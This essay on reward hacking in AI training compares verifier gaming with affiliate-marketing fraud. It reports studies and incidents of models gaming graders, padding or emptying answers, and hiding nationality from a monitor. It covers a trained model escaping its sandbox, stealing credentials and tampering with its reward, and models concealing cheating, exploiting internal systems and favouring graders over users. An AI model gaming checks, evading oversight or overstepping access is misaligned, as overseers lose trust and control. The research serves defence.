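NextCard's affiliates brought in real people who wanted a credit card, but the company needed people who would repay what they borrowed. A verifier can fail in the same way by rewarding an answer that is true but isn't what the developer asked for.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that training against a verifier can teach a model to cheat. Each task describes some trains, gives each one's direction, east or west, and asks for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The simplest verifier checks only whether the model's answer gives the right direction for every train in the task. A model can therefore pass by correctly listing each train's direction (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west), without giving a rule that applies to any other train.

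The researchers then wrote a stricter verifier that gives the trains new names before checking the answer. The rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions "train 0" fails because no train has that name any more.

They trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with each verifier. With the simple verifier, the reward and the stricter score rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the stricter score levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed close to zero. The runs differed only in the verifier, so the simple verifier almost certainly caused the cheating, although there was only one run of each kind.

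Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 of these tasks to finished models. GPT-5 used the shortcut on 4 tasks, and GPT-5 nano, the smallest version, used it on 368. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, GPT-5 nano found a valid rule only 3 per cent of the time and used the shortcut 74 per cent. This fits the earlier argument that cheating dominates where honest successes are rare. Some models disguised the list as a rule, for example by saying that a train goes east if it has one of several named cars.

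Verifiable rewards can teach the shortcut, but they don't always do so. Two of the open Olmo models had trained on verifiable rewards and never used it. A later Olmo model with more of this training used it on 13 tasks, where its predecessor had used it on none. The researchers argue that the shortcut is specific to models trained on verifiable rewards because no other model in their comparison used it. This goes a little too far, given the two Olmo models and the fact that the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained the GPT models.

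### The strongest case: proof checking

A proof checker is much harder to cheat than the simple train verifier, because it accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof or judge whether its argument sounds convincing. The machine-checked proofs that AI models produced in 2026 are therefore the best evidence for verification.

The checker rules out most of the other cheats. A faked result fails because a proof of a general statement has to cover every case, including those no test would try. A claim without proof earns no reward. A model might copy a proof, which would overstate its ability, but the proof would still be valid. This assumes that the checker works, the model can't alter it, and the proof adds no assumptions of its own.

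The remaining weak point is that the formal statement may not mean what somebody intended. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A careless translator might write, "For every such number, there are two numbers such that, if both are prime, they add up to it." This sounds similar but is trivially true, because 4 and 4 always satisfy it. Neither is prime, so the condition after "if" never applies. A checker would accept this one-line proof, even though it establishes nothing about primes.

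A person can find such a mistake by reading only the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. For a famous problem, many mathematicians know exactly what the statement should be. The check is harder for software, where a full description of what a program should do can run to many pages and still leave out something important. It is also harder in training, because nobody can read millions of statements. If the model writes its own formal statements and is rewarded for proving them, training will favour statements that are easy to prove.

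### How cheating spreads

Cheating on a programming exercise does little harm by itself, but it may teach a model to misbehave more generally. In November 2025, Anthropic reported experiments in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. According to Rogero, they became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research.

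Anthropic tried to correct this with further training on human feedback. The misbehaviour disappeared from casual conversations but persisted in more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only in conversation might have concluded that the problem was gone.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, worked better. During training, the prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable. A verifier that fails to detect a cheat will reward it whatever the prompt says, and if the prompt forbids cheating, that reward also teaches the model to disobey. Allowing cheating in the prompt avoids this. In a related experiment described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, a model trained on examples of cheating did not learn to cheat when the training prompts had asked for cheating.

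Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why inoculation works and have found gaps in it. Anthropic recommends it only as one of several safeguards. Inoculation also doesn't fix the verifier, so the model may still learn less about solving the task.

A larger experiment followed in August 2026. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Anthropic's Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. Each environment consists of a task, its software and its verifier. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model escaped from the restricted system it ran in, stole passwords and similar credentials, and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack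 in these tests.

However, the model appeared well behaved in tests with no obvious grader and no rewarded way to misbehave. Unlike the models in the 2025 experiments, it showed no sign of sabotaging research. The researchers think it was pursuing reward in the current task rather than some longer-term aim. They chose environments with known faults, so the experiment shows what could happen if a developer neglected its verifiers, but not how often this happens in normal training.

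OpenAI's experience suggests that models also cheat outside laboratory experiments. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models had exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages and later with administrator access. OpenAI discovered this after a crash, removed the models' access and continued training. Rogero argues that by then, training had reinforced the models' habit of looking for exploits together. Qi and colleagues are more cautious, calling cheating in training a plausible risk factor for recent incidents of this kind.

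### Do the newest models cheat less?

The best favourable evidence about finished models comes from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that launched a public set of tests in December 2026. Its test for cheating gives agents 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. An agent is counted as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

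Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Faisal gives a rate of 4.1 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. But xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 took the same test, which makes comparing them especially useful. The rate fell from 14.1 per cent for Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent for Opus 5.5. The confidence interval for the newer model runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so developers can't train on them as easily. It also pays for the public tests itself, although it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

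Earlier models did worse in a different test. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates for five models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 attempts each. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 cheated 11.4 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6 per cent, so OpenAI's models did not clearly improve across the three versions. The tasks were too different from Gray Swan's to show how much changed between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2.

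AISI also found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. A test that relied on questioning the model or reading its reasoning would therefore miss some of the cheating.

A low score could also mean that a model is reward-seeking, OpenAI's term for a model that bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model might avoid cheating in a test that seems designed to catch cheating, but still cheat elsewhere. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI, tested what the model o3 did when users wanted one thing and the grader rewarded another. The model favoured the grader, and did so more strongly as training went on. Nobody has shown that reward-seeking explains Gray Swan's results, but the model that Qi and colleagues trained also looked well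 behaved in ordinary tests.

Even if the newest models cheat less, verified rewards may not be the reason. Developers have also been repairing their verifiers and training models in other ways to behave well. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. It also says such cheating gets harder to reduce as models become more capable.

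## Would it be better to reward the steps than the outcome?

Rewarding good steps can work better than rewarding good outcomes, but only if the grader can identify which steps are good. The grader is usually a learned model, which is easier to fool than a check of the final answer. In an early experiment, training against such a grader improved a model's answers, but in two later studies accuracy stayed near zero or fell.

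### The argument for judging steps

Researchers call a reward for the result outcome supervision and a reward for each step on the way process supervision. The case for steps rests on four premises:

1. A right answer can come from bad reasoning, and an outcome reward then reinforces both.
2. A judgement on each step shows where a solution went wrong. On hard problems most attempts contain a mistake somewhere, so a zero for the whole attempt teaches little.
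3. If only the result counts, a model may reach it in a way that nobody would approve of, or by corrupting the measurement.
4. Somebody can tell a good step from a bad one.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives the first two as reasons step rewards are attractive for long reasoning problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task was to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", doubled the number and correctly answered 12.

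In their example of a corrupted measurement, an assistant is rewarded for users' overall satisfaction and might steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, a later change in their preferences doesn't increase the reward for the action that caused it.

The most demanding premise is that somebody can judge the steps. A developer can reward a chip layout for low power consumption without knowing how to design chips, but judging each design decision takes an expert. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend rewarding outcomes where a complete and reliable measure exists, and steps elsewhere.

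Pay-per-click rewarded a step towards a sale, whether or not the sale followed, but merchants only counted the clicks. A closer parallel to process supervision would be an editor who reads each affiliate's article and sets a fee according to how much it would help a buyer, so fake clicks would not raise the fee.

Steps in an argument are also easier to judge than clicks, because a reader can see whether a line of algebra follows from the line above but can't tell from a log why somebody clicked. However, Uesato and colleagues warn that the written steps may not show how the model reached its answer. In that case, a judge can approve the argument without learning anything about the model's actual process.

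### Two early experiments

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For the outcome version, a model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers repeatedly trained it on those that ended in the right answer. For the process version, they trained the model to imitate worked solutions written by people. They then trained two graders, one on whether final answers were right and the other on people's judgements of each step. They used each grader to train the imitating model further and to choose among its answers.

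People checked a sample of the solutions with right answers for mistakes in the reasoning.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then grader trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then grader trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows support the claim that an outcome reward leaves bad reasoning in place. The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The figures are 7.9 and 4.8 per cent counting only mistakes that both raters saw, and 31.7 and 18.0 per cent counting mistakes that either rater saw.

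The last two rows are more surprising, since the grader trained only on final answers did as well as the one trained on steps. Its predictions matched people's judgements of the steps 85 per cent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a grader than working out the answer. They also caution that a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer in mathematics, so the two kinds of feedback agree more than they would in other settings, where manipulating a user, for instance, may well increase the user's reported satisfaction.

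OpenAI researchers then tried harder problems and far more feedback. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 labels from people on the steps of 75,000 solutions. They trained a grader to estimate the probability $p_i$ that step $i$ is correct, and scored a whole solution by multiplying the estimates:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

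One doubtful step is enough to sink a solution. Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2 give a score of 0.18.

The grader then picked the best of many solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and 78.2 per cent of its choices were right. On 234 questions from exams too recent for the model to have seen, it reached 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer. The comparison between the two graders was unfair because they had learned from different solutions, so the researchers repeated it with smaller models and identical data. The grader trained on step labels again did better, at every quantity of data.

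This is good evidence that step labels make a better grader. It is weaker evidence that they make a better reward, because Lightman and colleagues used the grader only to choose among solutions from a fixed model. Training that model on the grader's scores would have pushed it towards solutions the grader overrated. The model could also have learned to exploit errors in the labels. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of the labels are wrong.

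### Training against a step grader

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used step graders as the reward and gave no reward for right answers. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME in two separate runs, each with a different published grader.

With the first grader, from the Skywork family, the score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 out of 1, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent. To measure the effect of wording, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. On these problems, the original model averaged 0.246, the trained model 0.641 and the reworded solutions 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for 43 per cent of the gain. The rest survived the rewording, but it can't reflect much real progress, because accuracy barely moved in training.

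With the other grader, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the score reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The grader checks each step for mistakes and gives the whole solution the score of its worst step, so a sentence without any mathematics scores well because it contains no mistakes. Similarly, an affiliate paid for never misleading customers could earn the money by making no claims at all.

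In an earlier test, Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On the small Skywork grader, the best string, typically full of words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and it worked almost as well on problems outside the search. The same search failed on the Qwen grader, which made that grader look robust. But deleting the question lowered the scores it gave by only 0.07 on average, so it can't be checking whether the solution answers the question.

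These runs were a hard test for the graders because the model could solve almost none of the problems, and cheating dominates when honest successes are rare. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Gupta and Joshi describe a case on the much easier GSM8K problems, where training against a step grader cut a model's accuracy from 71 to 31 per cent. The study that reported this drop avoided it by using the grader only when every attempt at a question had failed. The model can't learn anything from an outcome reward on those questions, so the grader could add useful feedback without ever overriding a correct answer.

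### A judge that makes no mistakes

Published graders have failed, but judging the reasoning might still work with a perfect judge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) describes a task that has one. A small program allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten facts, such as which tool the agent wants to use and whether it has broken rules before. These facts can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a computer can check them all and work out exactly which facts settle each decision. The model being trained must state the decision and cite the facts behind it.

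The exact reward combines precision $P$, the share of the cited facts that matter, with recall $R$, the share of the necessary facts that the model cited:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The grader deducts a little for a wrong decision or an overlong answer. If three facts settle a decision and the model cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, recall is 1, precision is 3/8 and the score is 0.55. A cruder grader that checks only whether the cited facts are enough to settle the decision would give the same answer full marks.

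The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against the exact reward and several faulty ones, for 150 steps each. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731.

| What the reward checked | True score at the end | Steps that taught nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons, exactly | 0.838 and 0.905 | 11 and 24 |
| Decision only | 0.714 | 137 |
| Whether the cited facts were enough | 0.667 and 0.639 | 68 and 51 |
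| Recall without precision | 0.692 | 75 |
| Reasons, with 15% random errors per fact | 0.678 and 0.648 | 0 and 0 |
| Reasons, as read by a language model | 0.865 | 26 |

(Where two figures are given, they come from two runs.) The outcome-only reward soon stopped providing a training signal because the model nearly always got the decision right, so all the responses in a group earned the same reward. This problem is specific to easy outcomes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could learn from final answers for thousands of steps because it kept getting some of them wrong. But the result shows that once a model's answers are right, an outcome reward can no longer improve its reasons.

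Training with the grader that checked whether the facts were enough gave worse results than no training. The model learned to pad its answers with irrelevant facts, and at the end of one run the grader's score was 0.940 when the true score was 0.667.

Arunkumar and colleagues also compared graders that give false credit with graders that withhold deserved credit. Let $s$ be the chance that a grader prefers the worse of two explanations, and $u$ the share of training steps that taught anything. The loss in true score, compared with exact rewards, was roughly

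$$1.81\,s\,u \ \text{ for graders that scored too high}, \qquad 0.77\,s\,u \ \text{ for graders that scored too low}$$

If a grader gets one comparison in five wrong and the model learns something from half the steps, the loss is about 0.18 when the errors give false credit and 0.08 when they withhold deserved credit. False credit does more harm because the model can learn to produce whatever earns it, while withheld credit mostly wastes good responses.

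The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and a second model, false credit again did more damage, but the estimated ratio was 3.2, with a plausible range from 1 to 10.5. The harm from the "enough facts" grader was also less than half as large as before, for reasons they could not find. Gupta and Joshi report a similar direction for random errors in unit tests. But Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of school mathematics in which randomly withholding credit did more harm than randomly giving false credit. A model can't learn to trigger a random error, so false credit is much less dangerous when errors are random.

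Few real tasks have a perfect judge of reasoning. The main exception is formal proof, where a checker verifies every step. But developers usually count an accepted proof as an outcome, so rewarding one doesn't fit neatly into either rewarding steps or rewarding outcomes.

### MONA: approval without results

A step can look harmless and still prepare a later cheat. Cookie stuffing works this way, since the planted cookie earns nothing until somebody buys. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such preparation even when every step has its own reward, because it credits a step with everything that follows. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step, training favours steps that increase

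$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

*MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), proposes crediting each step only with its own reward plus an overseer's approval, $r_t + a_t$. The approval $a_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what actually follows. This resembles an editor paying for an article on reading it, since a writer who gets that fee and no commission gains nothing by planting cookies.

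In the first MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that earned a reward for passing them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 1 point, and the model's code earns half a point on thorough tests and a full point on trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the code's reward to the tests' reward, so it favours trivial tests by 2 points to 1.5. MONA rewards the tests only for their own score, which is 1 either way, so the model has no reason to prefer trivial ones.

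Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but trivial, some with the same expected output every time. The code it produced did badly on separate, better tests. Training with MONA used the same scores and earned less reward, but produced better code.

In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model avoided naming nationalities but described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and based its decisions on the tone. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

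The protection depends on the overseer giving approval without using actual results. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate with the actual result of a fixed model's loan decision, the hidden signals came back.

MONA does nothing to prevent cheats that take a single step, such as flattering the user or writing code that recognises the test inputs. The model can also win approval by misleading the overseer. MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer wouldn't recognise as good. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A model trained with MONA would probably never have learned that move.

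Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, partly because developers could probably still notice cheating and correct it. Since then, OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for more than two months before the company found out, which weakens that reason. But the evidence for MONA is still limited, since both language-model experiments had only two steps and the third experiment used a simple grid.

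### Strong pay for part of a job

Economists have a general explanation for why partial measurements go wrong. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives. They argue that most jobs involve several tasks, and tying pay strongly to a measured task draws effort away from the others.

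Suppose a teacher will work 40 hours a week for a salary and doesn't mind how they are divided. Let $t_1$ be the hours spent on test scores and $t_2$ the hours spent on creativity, which nobody can measure. The school values the result at $t_1 \times t_2$, because neither is worth much without the other. On a plain salary, the teacher will split the time equally if the school asks, which gives $20 \times 20 = 400$. Any bonus for test scores means an hour on tests pays more than an hour on creativity, so the teacher spends all 40 hours on tests and the result is $40 \times 0 = 0$. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the tests measure $t_1$ perfectly.

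The example assumes that time spent on one task is lost to the other. If preparing for tests also made pupils more creative, a bonus would help both. Training AI on school mathematics is close to this case, because sound steps are usually the easiest way to a right answer.

The probabilities a model assigns to its possible responses must add up to 1, so training that makes high-scoring responses more common must make others rarer, including some that are better in ways the reward doesn't measure. An outcome reward can therefore make explanations worse when they don't affect the answer. Step rewards have the same problem whenever they measure only part of what makes a step good. The Qwen grader checked only for mistakes, so the model stopped attempting the problem. The "enough facts" grader didn't penalize irrelevant facts, so the model added more of them. An affiliate commission likewise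 pays for a sale whether or not the affiliate caused it.

The multitask result therefore supports a weaker reward wherever the measurement leaves out something important, whether it measures steps or outcomes. DeepSeek did something like this when it used its reward models only in the last few hundred training steps.

VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* mentions another remedy, splitting the job. One teacher gets a bonus for mathematics scores and concentrates on them, while another gets a salary for the work that is hard to measure. A developer could similarly give two models separate tasks and rewards. But this can fail, as it did in the loan experiment, where one model rewrote the applications and a separate, fixed model made the decisions. The first model still learned to covertly pass on nationality, because its reward depended on the second model's decisions.

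## What else kept pay-per-sale honest, and can training copy it?

Paying per sale did not stop affiliates from claiming sales they hadn't caused. Merchants and networks also held back commissions, inspected affiliates and expelled some of them, and a few advertisers ran experiments to find out which sales their advertising caused. AI developers can copy most of these safeguards, and some are easier to apply to a model than to an affiliate, because a developer can read every response and repeat a training run. But most of the evidence comes from small experiments, and every safeguard needs a person or system that can recognise a good result.

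### Paying later

In 2008, a merchant who caught an affiliate cheating would usually close its account and withhold that month's commission. Most merchants thought they could not recover earlier payments, so a cheat had little to lose. In *Delaying Payment to Deter Online Advertising Fraud*, Edelman proposed that merchants pay all affiliates later. In his illustration, a merchant has a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat within one month and an 80 per cent chance within three.

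Suppose a cheat spends $300 on adware traffic and earns $1,000 in commission from it. If the merchant pays after one month, the cheat collects half the time and makes $200 on average. If the merchant pays after three months, the cheat collects one time in five and loses $100 on average. A cheat who continues for all three months also risks losing three months' commission.

Edelman acknowledges that delay does less to deter cheats with low costs. If the traffic cost only $50, the cheat would still make $150 on average after the three-month wait, and planting cookies can cost almost nothing. Honest affiliates have to wait too, so Edelman suggests paying them a bonus and paying trusted affiliates sooner.

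*Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears* (Edelman, 2009) models delayed payment mathematically. The merchant can't tell honest affiliates from cheats when they join, but may find out later. The best delay depends on how many affiliates cheat, how fast the merchant detects them and how impatient each side is. Edelman used the model to estimate that the best delay would have eliminated 71 per cent of fraud at one leading network without lowering its profit, but no trial has confirmed this. Chief Marketer's *How To Reduce Affiliate Fraud* puts that delay at two to four months and says the network had 4,357 affiliates in 2007.

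Chief Marketer's columnist, a former sales director at an affiliate network, thought the plan unrealistic because affiliates would move to a network that paid faster, unless every network adopted the delay together. A merchant short of money might also use the extra months to declare honest sales fraudulent, and affiliates already had trouble checking what merchants reported.

The first objection is too strong as a general rule. Amazon was already paying about 60 days after the end of the month when Edelman compared payment terms in March 2008. But LinkShare, a large network, paid weekly, and a network with nothing special to offer might well lose affiliates by waiting. Some networks paid their biggest earners fastest. Clickbooth paid monthly by default but weekly to anyone earning more than $5,000 a week. Paying the biggest earners fastest is a bad policy if they are also the biggest cheats,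 as they were at eBay.

### Judging advice after the purchase

Training changes a model's behaviour directly, so the threat of withholding a reward doesn't work as a deterrent. Delaying the reward helps only if the grader gets new information in the meantime.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. The assistant can see the features and prices of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. Suppose the customer needs a television with 8K resolution. In ordinary training, a judge rates the assistant as soon as the conversation ends, when the customer still believes whatever the assistant said. In hindsight training, a simulated customer first decides what to buy and finds out whether it has 8K resolution. The judge then rates the assistant knowing the result.

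The researchers also scored how well each customer actually did. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys an unsuitable product scores −1. For a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,500 when a suitable television is available for $1,000 scores 0.67.

| Training of the assistant (Llama-2-7B) | Average rating, from −1 to 1 | Customer's actual score |
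|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The assistant trained on immediate ratings got almost perfect marks while most of its customers bought the wrong thing. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution, but this assistant said that two did. The assistant trained with hindsight told the customer that none did.

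Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another model on 200 people. Right after the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the version trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 to the hindsight version. Once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, they gave the immediate-rating version 2.65 and the hindsight version 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64 per cent for the immediate-rating version and 23 per cent for the hindsight version. Immediate ratings could not distinguish a good adviser from a misleading one, just as click counts could not distinguish buyers from people collecting points.

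However, nobody in the study spent their own money, and a language model supplied all the ratings used in training. The outcomes were also easy to simulate, because a table of features settled whether the television was suitable. No such table exists for most medical or business advice. Liang and colleagues accept that decisions with many stages would need a more elaborate simulation.

The simulation can be wrong without inviting cheating, provided that it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, because then a more persuasive sales pitch can't improve the simulated television. But a fixed simulator may become less accurate as training changes the model's behaviour. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, a fixed predictor of experimental results was initially about as useful as one that the researchers kept correcting with real experiments, but it became less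 reliable as the model it was used to train changed.

### Waiting for real events

Real outcomes avoid the need for a simulator, but a developer may have to wait months for them. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, got round the wait by using events that had already happened. They gave a model news articles published up to a certain date and asked for the probability of some later event. All the events came after the end of the model's original training data, so it could not have memorised the answers. For a forecast $p$, the reward was

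$$\log p \ \text{ if the event happened}, \qquad \log(1-p) \ \text{ if it did not}$$

A forecast of 90 per cent scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.3 if it doesn't. The model scores best on average when it reports its actual probability estimate, so it gains nothing by overstating its confidence.

After training on 5,120 questions, the model answered 293 new ones from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25, barely worse than the original model. The trained model also beat a model about seven times its size that hadn't had this training, which scored 0.211.

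A separate language model decided from later news whether each event had happened. It never saw the forecasts, so the model in training could not influence its decisions or exploit its mistakes by changing how it wrote. Any mistakes did add noise to the reward.

This method works because a forecast doesn't change the event. If a model gives advice or takes actions, the archive doesn't record what would have followed from actions nobody took, so the developer has to try them or simulate them. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses a benchmark of small businesses that agents run over many days. Optimising a daily score for restocking single products raised that score but lowered profit over 90 days. The score left out how one morning's order affects the next through dispatch fees, ageing stock and a shared cash balance.

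Rewarding the 90-day profit would fix that fault but create others. It is hard to tell from one profit figure which of hundreds of decisions were good. The model would also have 90 days to prepare a cheat. MONA, a method that approves each step without seeing its results, was designed to avoid this danger. Delaying payment gives a merchant more time to inspect the same sale, but a developer who delays the reward may also be rewarding longer schemes.

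### Inspection and expulsion

Some years after it gave up paid clicks, Commission Junction permanently banned Shop At Home Select, one of its largest loyalty-software affiliates. According to Datamation, the network had confirmed that one of the affiliate's partners was installing the software on people's computers without their consent. Shop At Home's owner, the Belcaro Group, corrected some problems but could not show that it controlled its partners. Belcaro blamed "misunderstandings and miscommunications".

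Under Commission Junction's policy, an affiliate that paid others to spread its software could lose its account over a single partner's violation, so it could not escape responsibility by leaving the violations to partners. The network gave up income by enforcing the policy, and it had removed two adware companies earlier that year.

But the inspection was slow. Edelman had published an analysis of Shop At Home two months before the ban. He told Datamation that the wrongful installations had gone on for months and that merchants would not get their commissions back. A payment delay would have helped, because merchants could have kept any commissions they had not yet paid.

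Inspection also fails if the affiliate can recognise the inspector. Edelman's *In Reply to Honey's Response* reports that the Honey browser extension checked whether a user had logged in to an affiliate network's administration pages, had a new account or had few reward points. If it found any of these signs of a tester, Honey followed the networks' rules. Honey replied that the code dated from before PayPal bought the company and appeared to affect less than 0.1 per cent of its traffic. The low figure is a weak defence, because testers are a tiny share of shoppers and a trick aimed at them would affect little traffic.

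Rakuten removed Honey in January 2026, and two other networks punished it that month. Impact.com suspended it on 16 January, and Awin suspended Honey's payments on 21 January after confirming it had broken the rules, according to PPC Land's *Awin confirms Honey violated affiliate policies suspends payments* (2026). Awin says Honey offered to let the networks or an agreed third party check its source code.

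Edelman, in *Honey Hiding from Testers*, doubts that Rakuten will keep Honey out permanently, because the expulsion costs the network revenue and some merchants will want the extension back. LinkShare, which later became part of Rakuten, once expelled the shopping extension Ebates and then quietly readmitted it. Edelman would prefer a large fine, based on what Honey gained, which the networks could spend on more testing. He helped to expose Honey, so he isn't neutral, but his argument about incentives doesn't depend on his neutrality.

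### Auditing a sample of rewarded responses

Unlike an affiliate network, a developer can choose which responses to audit after the model has written them, so the model can't behave well only when it is being audited. The model can still write responses that look right to the auditor, so the audit has to be better than the verifier it is checking.

The training record can't replace an audit. Moya and colleagues proved that the record can't reveal whether cheats exist, and that knowing some exist doesn't help to identify them. Any accepted response could be correct or a cheat, and the record would be the same either way. A program that reads only the record will therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can be sure to make cheats rarer without also making correct responses rarer.

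A modest number of audits is enough to find a common cheat. If a cheat makes up 1 per cent of accepted responses, 300 random audits have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one example. The same calculation applies to affiliates who made test purchases, but the developer doesn't have to buy anything.

Correcting the model is harder, because the same parameters affect cheats and correct responses. Let $g$ be the direction in which ordinary training would change the parameters to raise the acceptance rate, and let $h$ be the direction that would make the audited cheats more common. Moving against $h$ makes those cheats rarer, but may make correct responses rarer too. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of $h$ that lies along $g$:

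$$\text{update} = g - \lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{g \cdot g}\,g\right)$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The part in brackets is at right angles to $g$, so in a small enough step it doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate rises. The researchers assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, so every accepted response is either correct or a cheat. If the correction lowers the share of cheats by one percentage point without changing the acceptance rate, the share of correct responses must rise by one point.

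They tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which the last two digits were right but earlier ones were wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, cheats and failures.

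| Training | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Verifier's reward only | 2.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted responses | 95.2% |
| With audits of all accepted responses | 97.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the answers, so its reward suggested near-perfect success. Audits almost completely reversed this result, and auditing a quarter of the answers worked nearly as well as auditing them all.

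That is probably close to the best case. The audits were always right, and the prompts offered one obvious cheat, so auditing some examples of it would help suppress the rest. The mathematical guarantee requires audits to cover every cheat the model writes, and a real model may find many unrelated ones. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses would also take a lot of work at full scale. If the verifier had accepted half of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million responses, auditing a quarter of those would have meant more than 650,000 checks.

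### Who does the inspecting?

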